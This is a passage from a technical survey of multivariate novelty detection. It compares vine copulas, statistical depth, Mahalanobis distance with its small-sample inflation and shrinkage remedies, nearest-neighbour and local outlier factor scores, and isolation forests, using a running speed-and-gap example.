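Nearly all vine models keep this manageable by making the simplifying assumption. Under this assumption, c₁₃|₂ in the example has the same form at every gap, although its inputs may depend on the gap. According to *Non-Parametric Mutual Information Estimation with Vine Copulas* (2026), the assumption is exact for multivariate normal and t distributions and generally an approximation otherwise. *The partial vine copula* (2015) calls it "extremely unlikely" that real data satisfy the assumption strictly.

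The error can hide a new combination. Suppose speed and braking rise together at small gaps, but at large gaps one rises as the other falls. A simplified vine fits a single copula to both patterns, so it would also accept the large-gap pattern at a small gap, which is a new combination of three features that no pair reveals. *Simplified vine copula models* (2024) lists the size of such errors as an open question and recommends testing the assumption where it matters. It also argues that these models are still a huge improvement on the multivariate normal model, the usual alternative in many fields, which satisfies the same assumption.

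### What these detectors achieve

In the mobile network study, the method's scores correlated strongly with those of other detectors, but this does not show how many real faults it finds. Briol (2021) made this criticism in his UCLouvain master's thesis, *Anomaly detection using dependence trees and copulas*, and tested the method on data sets with known anomalies. He also extended the single tree to a full vine. On the five data sets where every method ran, the average ROC-AUC was 0.866 for HBOS, 0.934 for one tree of the vine, 0.936 for the full vine and 0.941 for a nearest-neighbour score. Modelling dependence improved detection on these data, but nearly all of the gain came from the first tree.

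The further trees can even make detection worse. On breast tumour data with 30 features, a full vine has 435 copulas, and Briol had only 200 training cases. The ROC-AUC fell from 0.964 with one tree to 0.941 with all of them. He suggests that the larger model overfitted, or that the tumours did not differ in the relations it added. The vine software failed altogether on the two data sets with the most features, 57 and 617.

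The 2026 detector of Pearson and colleagues keeps several candidate vines during fitting instead of committing to the best copula at each step. It gives each pair its own score, based only on the copula density, and averages the highest few. They tested it on four months of hourly water levels from four neighbouring sensors in a sewer network in northern Italy. In dry weather all four levels followed the same daily pattern, and rain raised them together. At some point the fourth sensor stopped following the others, although its readings stayed within their ordinary range. This is joint novelty in a working system, which the ECOD paper treats as unlikely.

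The detector labels a record ordinary or anomalous, or leaves it undecided if it could be either. Of 335 anomalous test records, it correctly labelled 273, missed 32 and left 30 undecided. Of 256 ordinary records, it wrongly flagged 21 and left 44 undecided. Both links of the first tree that involve the faulty sensor had clearly raised scores, so an operator would know where to look. On satellite images of forest, where the anomalies were diseased trees, the detector correctly labelled 67 of 77 anomalies and wrongly flagged 22 of 228 ordinary records.

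Pearson and colleagues used labelled anomalies both to fit the vine and to set the alarm thresholds, so these figures show how well it recognises further examples of the same fault. An agent that enters a new combination for the first time has no labelled examples of it. The shares of missed and wrongly flagged records also stay near or below 10 per cent partly because the method sets its thresholds for that error rate and leaves doubtful records undecided.

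Copulas can also produce anomalies of a known type for training and testing. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a paper on general-purpose outlier detection models, and the benchmark *MacrOData* (2026) both generate artificial data from Gaussian and vine copulas and then alter some of the ranks. To make a dependence anomaly, they either shuffle a state's ranks among its features or replace some ranks u with 1 − u. Replacing only the gap's rank this way turns (2, 2) into (2, −2).

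## Statistical depth and nearest-neighbour distance

Vine copulas need a fitted model for every pair of features, but two other families of detectors do not. Statistical depth methods score how central a state is in the training data, taking every direction into account, and nearest-neighbour methods score how far a state is from the closest training examples.

### Mahalanobis distance as a search over directions

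A direction u is a list of weights, one per feature, and it turns a state x into the single number uᵀx. The weights (1, 0) give speed alone, and (1, −1) give speed minus gap. A range check on d features looks only along the d feature axes. Squared Mahalanobis distance takes the worst result over all directions:

D²(x) = max over u of (uᵀ(x − μ))² / (uᵀΣu)

The numerator is the state's squared distance from the mean along u, and the denominator is the variance of the training data along u. The fraction is therefore the square of the state's distance from the mean along u, measured in standard deviations.

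To prove the formula, write v = x − μ, so that uᵀv = (Σ^½u)ᵀ(Σ^−½v). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (aᵀb)² ≤ (aᵀa)(bᵀb), then gives

(uᵀv)² ≤ (uᵀΣu)(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Dividing by uᵀΣu shows that no direction can give a value above vᵀΣ⁻¹v, which is D². The direction u = Σ⁻¹v reaches this bound, because uᵀv and uᵀΣu then both equal D².

For the fast, close car at (2, −2), with correlation 0.9, Σ⁻¹v is (20, −20), so the car is most extreme in speed minus gap. That difference is 4 for this car, and its standard deviation is √0.2 ≈ 0.45. Dividing 4 by √0.2 and squaring the result gives the squared Mahalanobis distance, 80.

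A box rotated to align with the principal components still checks only d directions. Suppose a state with 20 features lies two standard deviations from the mean on every rotated axis. It passes a rotated box with bounds at three standard deviations, but its D² is 20 × 4 = 80, so it is nearly nine standard deviations out in the direction where it is most extreme.

### Halfspace depth

In 1975 John Tukey proposed halfspace depth, which is found by searching all directions and doesn't use a mean or a covariance matrix. Zuo and Serfling (2000), in *General Notions of Statistical Depth Function*, define the halfspace depth of a state as the smallest probability in any closed halfspace that contains it. With two features, a closed halfspace is everything on one side of a straight line, including the line. One can picture turning a line through the state until one side holds as few training states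 as possible.

This example uses eight training states: (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The table compares the full search with one that uses only vertical and horizontal lines.

| State | Smallest share, axes only | Halfspace depth |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5/8 | 4/8 |
| (1, 1) | 3/8 | 2/8 |
| (1, −1) | 3/8 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| (2, −2) | 1/8 | 0 |

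The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) look equally central when speed and gap are considered separately. But speed minus gap is at most 1 in the training set and is 2 at (1, −1), so a slanted line through (1, −1) has no training states on its far side.

For normally distributed data, the halfspace depth of a state at Mahalanobis distance D is the probability of lying more than D standard deviations out on one side. This probability falls as D grows, so depth and Mahalanobis distance rank states identically. The depth is about 0.02 for (2, 2) and 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for (2, −2). The two rankings can differ when the data are not normally distributed.

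### Projection depth

Projection depth keeps the standardised deviation but replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the data from their own median:

PD(x) = 1 / (1 + max over u of |uᵀx − med(uᵀX)| / MAD(uᵀX))

Here uᵀX is the training data projected onto u. For normal data, the MAD is about 0.67 standard deviations, so the depth is 0.25 at (2, 2) and 0.07 at (2, −2).

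Medians make the score hard to corrupt. According to Zuo and Serfling, the deepest point under projection depth stays bounded until about half the data are corrupted. For halfspace depth, the limit is typically a third.

In *Anomaly detection using data depth*, Mozharovskyi and Valla (2022) simulated a production line with two measurements per item. With 500 training items, bounds on each measurement caught three of four faulty items, and a Mahalanobis ellipse caught all four. When they trained on only 25 items, including the four faulty ones, the ellipse stretched so far that it accepted all four, but projection depth still rejected them.

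They also compared projection depth with autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input. When more than 10 per cent of the training data were anomalies, the autoencoders failed in most runs, while projection depth kept working with up to 45 per cent anomalies. The anomalies lay at least 1.5 times as far out as any ordinary training state, so this experiment tests resistance to bad training data more than sensitivity to subtle combinations.

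The worst direction can also explain an alarm. In another simulation, Mozharovskyi and Valla placed a cluster of anomalies in the direction (0.872, −0.489) from the centre. For the least deep anomaly, the search returned nearly the same direction, (0.863, −0.505). An engineer could tell from these weights that the first feature was too high relative to the second.

### Four properties of a depth function

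Many functions could rank states from the centre outwards. Zuo and Serfling require four properties, which Regina Liu had introduced in 1990 for another depth:

- Affine invariance: changing units, or replacing features by independent linear combinations of them, leaves the depth unchanged.
- Maximality at the centre: if the distribution has a centre of symmetry, depth is highest there.
- Decrease outwards: depth never rises as a state moves away from the deepest point along a straight line.
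- Vanishing at infinity: depth approaches zero as a state moves infinitely far away.

*Statistical Depth for Interval Data* (2026) still bases its definition on these four properties. Halfspace and projection depth satisfy all of them, as does 1/(1 + D²) for symmetric distributions if the estimated mean and covariance are well behaved.

Liu's simplicial depth can violate the third. With one feature, it is the chance that a state lies between two random training values, inclusive. If the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, the depth rises from 12/25 at 0.5 to 15/25 at 1, even though 1 is farther from the centre.

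### The cost of searching every direction

The standard exact algorithm for halfspace depth takes time proportional to n^(d−1) log n for n training states with d features, according to *Statistical depth meets computational geometry* (2015). With a thousand states, going from two features to ten multiplies the running time by 10²⁴. A much faster exact method is unlikely, because the problem is NP-hard when the number of features is not fixed.

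The usual shortcut is to try a limited number of random directions and keep the lowest depth found. This can overestimate depth but never underestimate it, so any error makes a strange state look more central than it is. Nagy, Dyckerhoff and Mozharovskyi (2019), in *Uniform convergence rates for the approximated halfspace and projection depth*, bound this error for a broad family of elliptical distributions, for which halfspace depth is at most 0.5. With 1,000 directions, the bound is about 0.01 for three features, 0.08 for five, 0.20 for ten and 0.31 for twenty. They conclude that purely random directions are too imprecise for practical use above five features.

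When there are many features, random directions rarely come close to the one that matters. With two features, half of all directions lie within 45 degrees of a given line. With ten, about 1.5 per cent do, and with fifty, about seven in a billion.

A guided search does better. Mozharovskyi and Valla used a data set of 1,000 states, 5 per cent of which were anomalies displaced along the direction in which ordinary data varied least. With ten features, a search that repeatedly narrowed in on the most promising directions found the anomalies using 200 directions per state, and took under 20 seconds for the whole data set. With fifty features, purely random search failed, and an optimiser that adjusted its directions step by step found only some of the anomalies.

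### States outside the hull

Any state outside the convex hull of the training data has a halfspace depth of zero, because some halfspace contains that state and no training data. In the eight-state example, (1, −1) and (2, −2) both have depth zero, although the second is twice as far from the centre. *Bridging centrality and extremity* (2015) therefore calls the sample version useless outside the data cloud. With many features, this affects ordinary states too. For example, most of the test images of Balestriero and colleagues would have depth zero with 30 features.

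Halfspace depth can also score anomalies too high. When Mozharovskyi and Valla added a tight cluster of 10 anomalies to 90 ordinary states, projection depth separated the two groups completely, but no threshold on halfspace depth did. Anomalies in such a cluster raise one another's halfspace depth, while an ordinary state on the edge of the hull may be the only point in its smallest halfspace.

*Bridging centrality and extremity* extends halfspace depth beyond the hull by fitting the tails of the data with extreme value statistics. *Illumination depth* (2019) instead measures the volume that a central region of the data gains when its hull expands to include the new state. Projection depth is positive everywhere, so it needs no such extension. In the normal example, it falls from 0.07 at (2, −2) to 0.04 at (4, −4).

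### Holes and gaps between clusters

The empty centre of a ring of training states has halfspace depth 0.5, the highest of any point, because any line through it leaves half the ring on each side. Zuo and Serfling intended this behaviour, since a ranking from one centre outwards has to ignore separate clusters. They regard a score that follows the clusters as a density, which serves a different purpose.

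A novelty check needs to detect holes in the training data. *Data Depth as a Risk* (Castellanos and Mozharovskyi, 2025) shows that halfspace depth is the smallest error a straight cut can make when separating one state from the training data, and it replaces the straight cut with other classifiers, including ones with curved boundaries. A curved boundary can isolate a state between two clusters, which a straight one can't. If the classifier is too flexible, though, it could isolate every state, and all depths would fall to zero.

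Local depth changes the reference data instead. Wang, Leblanc and McNicholas (2025), in *β-integrated local depth and corresponding partitioned local depth representation*, build on a method with three steps:

1. Reflect every training state through the new state x and add the reflections to the data, so that x becomes the centre.
2. Keep the share β of the original training states that lie deepest in this doubled set.
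3. Compute the depth of x among the states kept.

Local depth with β = 1 is the ordinary depth. Wang and colleagues compared the two on two classes with two features, one spread over a ring and the other over two concentric discs that partly overlapped it. They assigned each state to the class in which it was deeper. Accuracy was 50.5 per cent with ordinary depth, about the same as guessing, and about 74 per cent with local depth. Local depth raised accuracy from 61 to 85 per cent on two interlocking half-moons but barely changed it on two elliptical clouds.

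Local depth misses a novel state at the exact centre of a symmetrical hole in the training data. The nearest training states surround that point evenly, so it is the deepest point of its neighbourhood for every β. A state clearly off the centre has most of its neighbours on one side and gets a low score. Local depth measures whether a state is central among its neighbours, which may all be far away.

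### Nearest-neighbour distance

The k-nearest-neighbour distance of a state is its distance to the k-th closest training example. Setting k above 1 prevents a single stray example from making a strange state look familiar. In a log of a thousand moments from the speed and gap example, the closest state to (2, 2) would typically be less than 0.1 away, and the closest to (2, −2) about 1.9 away.

This score is high in the empty middle of a ring of training states. For example, 100 training states spaced evenly on a circle of radius √2 give each feature a variance of 1. With k = 4, a new state on the circle, midway between two adjacent training states, scores 0.13. The centre scores 1.41, although its Mahalanobis distance is zero.

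Whether the empty centre scores higher than a state on the circle depends on k. The centre always scores 1.41, because every training state is equally far from it, but the score of a state on the circle rises as k grows. Once k reaches 35, about a third of the data, the state on the circle scores higher.

Nearest-neighbour distance also depends on how the features are scaled, because Euclidean distance is not affine invariant. If the gap is measured in units ten times smaller, its values grow tenfold and the circle becomes a long ellipse. With k = 4, the centre then scores 1.48 and an ordinary state on the long side scores 1.33, so the score barely separates the hole from the data. Standardising each feature removes the dependence on units but still treats a step along a correlation the same as a step across it. Measuring distance with the inverse covariance matrix also accounts for correlation,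 provided one matrix suits all the data.

The nearest-neighbour detector also has to keep its training log, or a sample of it, at run time, whereas a Mahalanobis detector with ten features stores only 65 numbers (ten means and 55 variances and covariances). With many features, the distances to near and far examples become similar, which weakens any neighbour score.

### Local outlier factor

A single distance threshold works badly when some regions hold many training states and others few. Half a unit might be a normal spacing between motorway states but a large gap among slow-traffic states. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Markus Breunig and three colleagues introduced in 2000, compares the density around a state with the density around its neighbours:

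1. Find the k nearest training examples of the state x.
2. For each neighbour o, take the distance from x to o, or the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour if that is larger. This limit stops very close pairs from dominating the score.
3. Average these k values and take the reciprocal as the local density of x.
4. Compute the same density for each neighbour, and divide the neighbours' average density by that of x.

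A factor near 1 means x is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a larger factor means it is more isolated. On the 100-state ring with k = 4, a new state on the circle has a factor of 1.0 and the centre has a factor of 8.0. The centre's factor falls to 1 when k is raised to 34, or when k stays at 4 and the tenfold stretch is applied.

The number of neighbours, k, has to exceed the size of any clump of anomalies in the training data. Otherwise, the anomalies in a clump will be close enough to their k nearest neighbours to look normal. Wang and colleagues used k = 20 for a simulated data set with scattered outliers, but k = 91 for one whose 100 outliers formed four groups. Choosing k is hard without labelled anomalies. In *From Zero to Hero*, the plain nearest-neighbour distance does better than LOF on some data sets and worse on others.

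### Depth and neighbour scores on real data

Castellanos and Mozharovskyi compared their new depths with LOF on nine public data sets. A depth based on a support vector machine with curved boundaries averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.87, against 0.78 for LOF, and scored higher than LOF on five of the nine. On one set it scored 0.99, while LOF scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Clumped anomalies could produce such a low LOF score, since LOF used at most 30 neighbours.

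Straight cuts can also work well with many features. On images of handwritten digits, Castellanos and Mozharovskyi treated one digit at a time as normal and the other nine as anomalies. A depth based on logistic regression, which uses one weighted sum of the pixels for each image it scores, averaged 0.97, and Deep SVDD, a neural-network detector, averaged 0.95. On images of clothing, the depth scored 0.92 and Deep SVDD 0.93. Whole classes of different objects are easier to detect than a familiar object with one unfamiliar combination of parts, so these scores are weak evidence of how well either method detects such combinations.

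Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches by replacing the ordinary distance in LOF with one based on how deep each state lies in the data reflected around another state. On a set of 3,443 waveforms, of which 2.9 per cent were outliers, they flagged as many records as there were true outliers. Of the records each method flagged, 6 per cent were true outliers for local depth, 22 per cent for LOF and 32 per cent for the combination. On a breast-cancer set, the figures were 15 per cent for ordinary depth, 21 per cent for LOF and 34 per cent for a related combination.

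The gains were smaller or absent on the other three sets, and on two of the five the best locality setting was β = 1, which means no localisation. Wang and colleagues also chose each method's settings to maximise its precision on the labelled outliers. An engineer whose log has no labelled anomalies could not tune k or β this way and would probably get lower precision.

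## Sampling theory on the cost of joint estimation

A range check on 100 features needs 200 bounds. A Mahalanobis distance on the same features needs 5,150 estimates, made up of 100 means, 100 variances and 4,950 covariances. A log of 200 states holds 20,000 readings, or about four per estimate.

Each estimated entry is close to its true value. With 200 states, the estimated correlation between two unrelated features typically differs from zero by about 0.07. But calculating the distance involves inverting the whole matrix, and the small errors add up.

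### A hundred features and two hundred states

Suppose the 100 features have a joint normal distribution. The squared distance D² of an ordinary state, computed from the true mean and covariance, then follows a chi-square distribution with 100 degrees of freedom. Its average is 100, and 1 per cent of ordinary states exceed 136, so 136 is the textbook alarm threshold. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Test for Assessing Multivariate Normality* (2019) gives a common rule for when this distribution also fits distances computed from a sample. The number of states n, and n minus the number of features d, should both exceed 30, and here they are 200 and 100.

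That rule concerns the states that went into the estimate. New states from the same source behave differently:

| Training states | Average D², training states | Average D², new ordinary states | New ordinary states above 136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99.5 | 204 | 97% |
| 500 | 99.8 | 126 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 111 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 101 | 1.3% |

With 200 training states, an alarm meant to go off for 1 per cent of ordinary states goes off for nearly all new ones. Testing the alarm on the training states does not reveal this, because fewer than one in 10,000 of them scores above the threshold of 136. An extreme training state stretches the fitted ellipsoid towards itself, so no training state can score above (n − 1)²/n, which is 198 here, whereas the mean score for new states is higher than 198.

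The figures don't depend on the true correlations, but they assume that states are sampled independently. Readings taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so 10,000 of them from one drive may provide only as much information as a few hundred independent ones.

### Where the inflation comes from

Let x̄ be the sample mean and S the sample covariance matrix, with divisor n − 1. The squared distances of the training states add up to

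Σ (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (xᵢ − x̄) = trace(S⁻¹ × (n − 1)S) = (n − 1)d

Their average is therefore d(n − 1)/n, or 99.5, for any data, even if S is a terrible estimate.

Two errors raise the average for a new state. The smaller one comes from the sample mean x̄, which has its own variance, so the variance of x − x̄ is (n + 1)/n times that of x.

The larger one comes from the inverse. Take one feature, say the gap, and predict it from the other 99 by linear regression. The gap's diagonal entry in S⁻¹ is 1 divided by the variance left over after that prediction. A regression with 99 predictors and 200 states fits a lot of noise, so the leftover variance comes out at about half its true value, and any deviation from the prediction looks too large. For normal data, the leftover sum of squares, divided by the true leftover variance, follows a chi-square distribution with n − d degrees of freedom, and the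 reciprocal of such a variable averages 1/(n − d − 2). S⁻¹ is therefore (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) times too large on average. Multiplying the two errors gives

average D² of a new state = d × (n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − d − 2))

For d = 100 and n = 200, this is 100 × 39,999 / 19,600 ≈ 204. For speed and gap, with a thousand moments, the factor is 1.004, so it barely affects the earlier two-feature calculations.

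An engineer can correct the false-alarm rate by setting the threshold on states held back from the estimate. For 200 training states, the right 1 per cent threshold is about 320. *Density Estimation*, lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a related method that works with any density estimate. It adds the new state to the training data, estimates the density of the whole set, and raises an alarm if the density at the new state ranks among the lowest few. The false-alarm rate is right for any sample size and any distribution, however poor the density estimate.

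Sensitivity remains lower, though. Suppose the fast, close car (2, −2) has 98 other features that are ordinary and unrelated to speed and gap. With the true covariance matrix and a threshold of 136, its distance exceeds the threshold practically every time. With a matrix estimated from 200 training states and a threshold of 320, it does so about three times in four.

### Distorted eigenvalues

The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along its principal axes. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the sample eigenvalues spread out. In 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur showed that when d and n are both large and q = d/n is below 1, the sample eigenvalues fill the interval from (1 − √q)² to (1 + √q)².

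For 100 features, that interval runs from 0.086 to 2.9 with 200 states and from 0.81 to 1.21 with 10,000 states. *Numerical Implementation of the QuEST Function* (2016) calls the sample eigenvalues "a very distorted version" of the true ones whenever the number of features d is not negligible compared with the number of states n.

The average eigenvalue is still 1, so the total variance looks correct. Inversion turns 0.086 into 11.7 and 2.9 into 0.34, and the average of the inverted values is 1/(1 − q) = 2, which is the doubling in the table. The error is worst along the axes with the smallest variance. Joint novelty detection relies on those same axes, since (2, −2) stands out only because speed minus gap hardly varies. In a small sample, some features appear tightly related only by chance.

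Measurement noise makes this worse. In *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension*, Gavish, Talmon and colleagues (2019) study data in which a few underlying variables drive many noisy measurements. They report that the Mahalanobis distance can fail completely when n and d are similar, depending on the noise level.

### Fewer states than features

If n is no larger than d, S has no inverse. Fifty states with 100 features span only 49 directions, so S assigns the other 51 zero variance. *High dimensionality* (2019) points out that one can still compute the distance inside the 49-dimensional subspace by using the Moore–Penrose generalised inverse in place of S⁻¹.

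This distance is of little use as a novelty score. If the 50 states are in general position, they all have the same squared distance, 49²/50 ≈ 48, so the score doesn't distinguish central training states from extreme ones. The generalised inverse also gives no weight to the 51 missing directions. A new state that differs from the training mean only along those directions scores zero, even though the log contains nothing like it.

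### Shrinkage

The usual remedy is to mix S with a simpler matrix:

S_α = (1 − α)S + αT

The target T is often the identity matrix times the average variance. *Some Statistical Problems with High Dimensional Financial data* (2018) explains that S is unbiased but very unstable with many features, while T hardly varies from sample to sample but may be far from the true covariance. Mixing S with T also brings the eigenvalues back closer together. In the example of uncorrelated features, α = 0.5 raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0.086 to 0.54, so inversion multiplies by about 2 in that direction instead of 12.

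Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf showed in 2004 how to estimate a good α from the data. According to *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator* (2013), their method minimises the expected squared error over the entries of the matrix, and works best when d/n is large or the true eigenvalues are close together. Strong correlations push the eigenvalues apart, so the method helps least on data where joint novelty is easiest to define. Squared error is also not quite the right criterion for a novelty detector, because an error of 0.1 counts the same in an eigenvalue of 1.9 as in an eigenvalue of 0.1, although the second error can double or halve a distance.

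Shrinkage weakens real correlations along with accidental ones. For speed and gap with correlation 0.9, it gives:

| Weight α on the target | D² of (2, 2) | D² of (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |

At α = 1 the distance ignores correlation and becomes a per-feature score. Some detectors use such a score from the start. *MMDCP* (2025), a method for detecting outliers and classifying the remaining cases, uses a modified Mahalanobis distance that needs only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, citing the difficulty of estimating the rest. It can still guarantee its false-alarm rate, but it can't separate (2, 2) from (2, −2).

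Other methods correct each eigenvalue by its own amount. *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012) works back from the sample eigenvalues through the Marchenko–Pastur equation, but only when there are more states than features. *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) describes a cruder version called clipping, which treats all eigenvalues inside the Marchenko–Pastur interval as noise, replaces them with one constant, and leaves the rest unchanged.

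Clipping can discard a real relation. Suppose two of the 100 features have correlation ρ and the rest are independent. In the limit of many features, this pair produces eigenvalues outside the interval only if ρ exceeds √(d/n), which is 0.71 for 200 states and 0.1 for 10,000. With 200 states, clipping would therefore erase a correlation of 0.5, even though it would be easy to find by checking the 4,950 pairwise correlations, because the largest chance correlation would be only about 0.28.

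### Factor models

A factor model assumes that a few hidden causes produce all the correlations. Traffic density, for example, might drive speed, gap and brake pressure together. The covariance matrix then has the form

Σ = BBᵀ + Ψ

where B holds the effect of each hidden cause on each feature, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of the variances peculiar to single features. Three causes and 100 features need about 400 numbers instead of 5,050, and the matrix has an inverse as long as every entry on the diagonal of Ψ is positive.

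A factor model needs fewer samples if its assumption holds. However, it may not assign a separate factor to a relation between only two features, and it then treats their remaining variation as independent. A state that breaks only that relation gets too low a novelty score, as it would after clipping.

### Robust estimates

None of these methods protects against faulty training data. Even with only two features, the dinosaurs fell inside an ellipse fitted to data that included them. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) reviews the standard defence, the minimum covariance determinant. This method searches for the subset of a given size, often about half the data, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning the subset that fits in the smallest ellipsoid. The mean and covariance of that subset then define the distance.

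Setting half the data aside hurts the estimate when there was too little data to begin with. With 100 features, the covariance matrix of any 100 of the 200 states is singular, so all subsets of that size tie with a determinant of zero.

Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2017), in *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*, solve this by mixing each subset's covariance matrix with a target matrix, as shrinkage does. The mixed matrix has an inverse for any number of features, and in their simulations the estimator stayed resistant to bad data. If the target is diagonal, weighting it heavily again removes the correlations.

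### Density estimates without an assumed shape

All these methods describe the training data with one ellipsoid. A kernel density estimate can also fit rings and distinct clusters. It places a smooth bump of width h on every training state and averages the bumps.

Wide bumps blur the density, and narrow ones leave gaps between training states. *Density Estimation* puts the squared blurring error in proportion to h⁴ and the random error in proportion to 1/(nhᵈ), for densities with bounded second derivatives. The best compromise is h proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), which gives

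mean squared error ∝ n^(−4/(4+d))

No other estimator converges faster over that whole class of densities, so a faster rate requires further assumptions. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 18 times as much data with one feature, 3,200 times with ten, and 10²⁶ times with a hundred.

*The curse of dimensionality*, another set of lecture notes, uses the rate to calculate that matching the accuracy of 100 states with one feature takes 251 states with two features and 63,096 with eight. The calculation ignores the constants in front of the rate, which also depend on d.

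One can include the constants by assuming a particular distribution, as Bernard Silverman did for a well-known table in his 1986 textbook. For independent standard normal features and normal bumps of the best width, the relative mean squared error at the centre works out as

(1 − s^(−d/2))² + ((s² − 1)^(−d/2) − s^(−d)) / n, where s = 1 + h²

Keeping this below 0.1 takes the following numbers of states:

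| Features | States needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 8 | about 43,700 |
| 10 | about 842,000 |
| 20 | about 19 trillion |

The centre is where the data are densest. A novelty detector has to judge density at the edge, where there are far fewer examples.

*Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates* (Scott and Wand, 1991) found that joint estimation needs substantially fewer samples when error is measured by averaging absolute errors instead of squared ones. A detector also needs only a rough idea of where the data are, not the exact density. *Density Estimation* calls precise estimation "hopeless" in high dimensions and suggests keeping the bandwidth h fixed and estimating the blurred density instead. The error in estimating the blurred density shrinks at a rate that does not depend on d.

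Blurring reduces sensitivity in the same way as shrinkage. With h equal to one standard deviation, it lowers the correlation between speed and gap from 0.9 to 0.45 and the squared distance of (2, −2) from 80 to 7.3. With many features, the blurred density at an ordinary state may also be smaller than the error in estimating it.

The notes also suggest assuming the features are independent and multiplying their separate densities, which again scores each feature on its own. The copula method for the mobile network made a weaker assumption by linking the features in a tree.

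### Distances that become nearly equal

Nearest-neighbour scores don't require estimating a covariance matrix or a density, but they do require distances that vary enough to distinguish near states from far ones. For independent standard normal features, the distance between two random states is about √(2d), where d is the number of features, with a standard deviation of about 1 regardless of d. With 100 features, the distance is about 14.1 ± 1, so most states are about equally far from each other.

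Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general version. Let D be the distance from a new state to a random training state. If the variance of D divided by its mean goes to zero as features are added, then for any ε above zero and a fixed number of training states,

P(farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance) → 1

They also measured the effect on a million simulated states with independent, evenly spread features. The farthest state was about ten million times as far away as the nearest when there was one feature, and four times as far away as the nearest when there were 20. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) extends the result to training sets that grow with the number of features, but more slowly than exponentially, and concludes that nearest-neighbour methods "effectively break down" in high dimensions.

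Other simulations by Beyer and colleagues show that this conclusion is too broad. When each feature was half the previous one plus new random variation, the contrast vanished almost as fast as with independent features. But when two hidden variables determined every feature, the contrast stayed at its two-dimensional level up to 100 features. Durrant and Kabán later proved the converse of the theorem in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful* and applied it to models with linear hidden variables, which include the factor model. If a hidden cause affects every feature, each added feature repeats some of the same information, and the differences between distances can grow as fast as the distances.

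Real data can fall between these cases. Beyer and colleagues examined about 13,500 images, each described by 64 colour features. For 15 per cent of the query images, at least half the collection was no more than three times as far away as the nearest neighbour.

### Irrelevant features

In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) complain that researchers lump several problems together as the "curse of dimensionality". Their tutorial of the same year, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, argues that concentration of distances is not the main problem. An outlier that deviates in every feature becomes easier to detect as features are added. Much of the difficulty comes from features in which the outlier looks ordinary, because they add noise to the distance but no signal.

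If a state has 100 independent standard normal features, its squared distance from the mean averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. A state with every feature at 2 has a squared distance of 400. If only ten features are at 2 and the others are ordinary, the average is 130. With two features at 2, it is 106, which is well within the normal spread.

Joint novelty in speed and gap is a case of this kind, because it involves only two features. Even with a perfect covariance matrix, the detector catches only about one in four states with (2, −2) among 998 irrelevant features instead of 98, because the squared distance averages 1,078 against a 1 per cent threshold of 1,107. More training data would not raise that rate, since the covariance matrix is already exact.

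Concentration also harms thresholds more than rankings. Zimek and colleagues note that outliers may still rank highest even when scores are almost identical. ROC-AUC depends only on the ranking, so it would not reveal the problem with thresholds.

One response is to look for outliers in small groups of features, but different outliers may be detectable only in different groups, and d features have 2ᵈ possible groups. Zimek and colleagues also warn that if one searches enough groups, any state will look strange in one of them.

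A check of every pair remains sensitive after correcting for this search. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, so a total false-alarm rate of 1 per cent allows each pair about one false alarm in 495,000 checks. For normal data and 200 training states, the threshold for each pair is then D² ≈ 28. The fast, close car scores around 80 on its own pair of features, so the pairwise check would almost always catch it, whereas the full 100-feature distance missed one in four. The pairwise check would miss a state in which every pair of features is familiar but some combination of three is not. Checking triples means 161,700 groups for 100 features, and the number keeps rising steeply with group size.

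## Simulations of isolation forests with straight and slanted cuts

An isolation forest chooses features at random, so it doesn't have to check every pair or triple of them. It also doesn't compute distances or estimate a density. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) proposed separating anomalies directly instead of first building a profile of normal data. Anomalies are rare and differ from the rest of the data, so a few random cuts usually isolate one, while a state in the middle of the data takes many.

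### Building a tree and scoring a state

The forest builds each tree in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of training states, usually 256.
2. Pick a feature at random, and pick a cut at random between its lowest and highest values in the sample.
3. Divide the sample at the cut, and repeat step 2 in each part, using that part's own lowest and highest values.
4. Stop when a part holds a single state, or after eight cuts in a row.

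To score a state, the forest sends it down every tree and counts the cuts on its path. If the path ends in a part that still holds several training states, the forest adds the average number of cuts that separating them would take. With E(h) for the average path length over all trees, usually 100 of them, and n for the sample size, the score is

s = 2^(−E(h)/c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

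Here H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i. The constant c(n) is the average path length in a random tree of n states, about 10.2 for 256 states. A state whose average path length equals c(n) scores 0.5, and shorter paths bring the score closer to 1.

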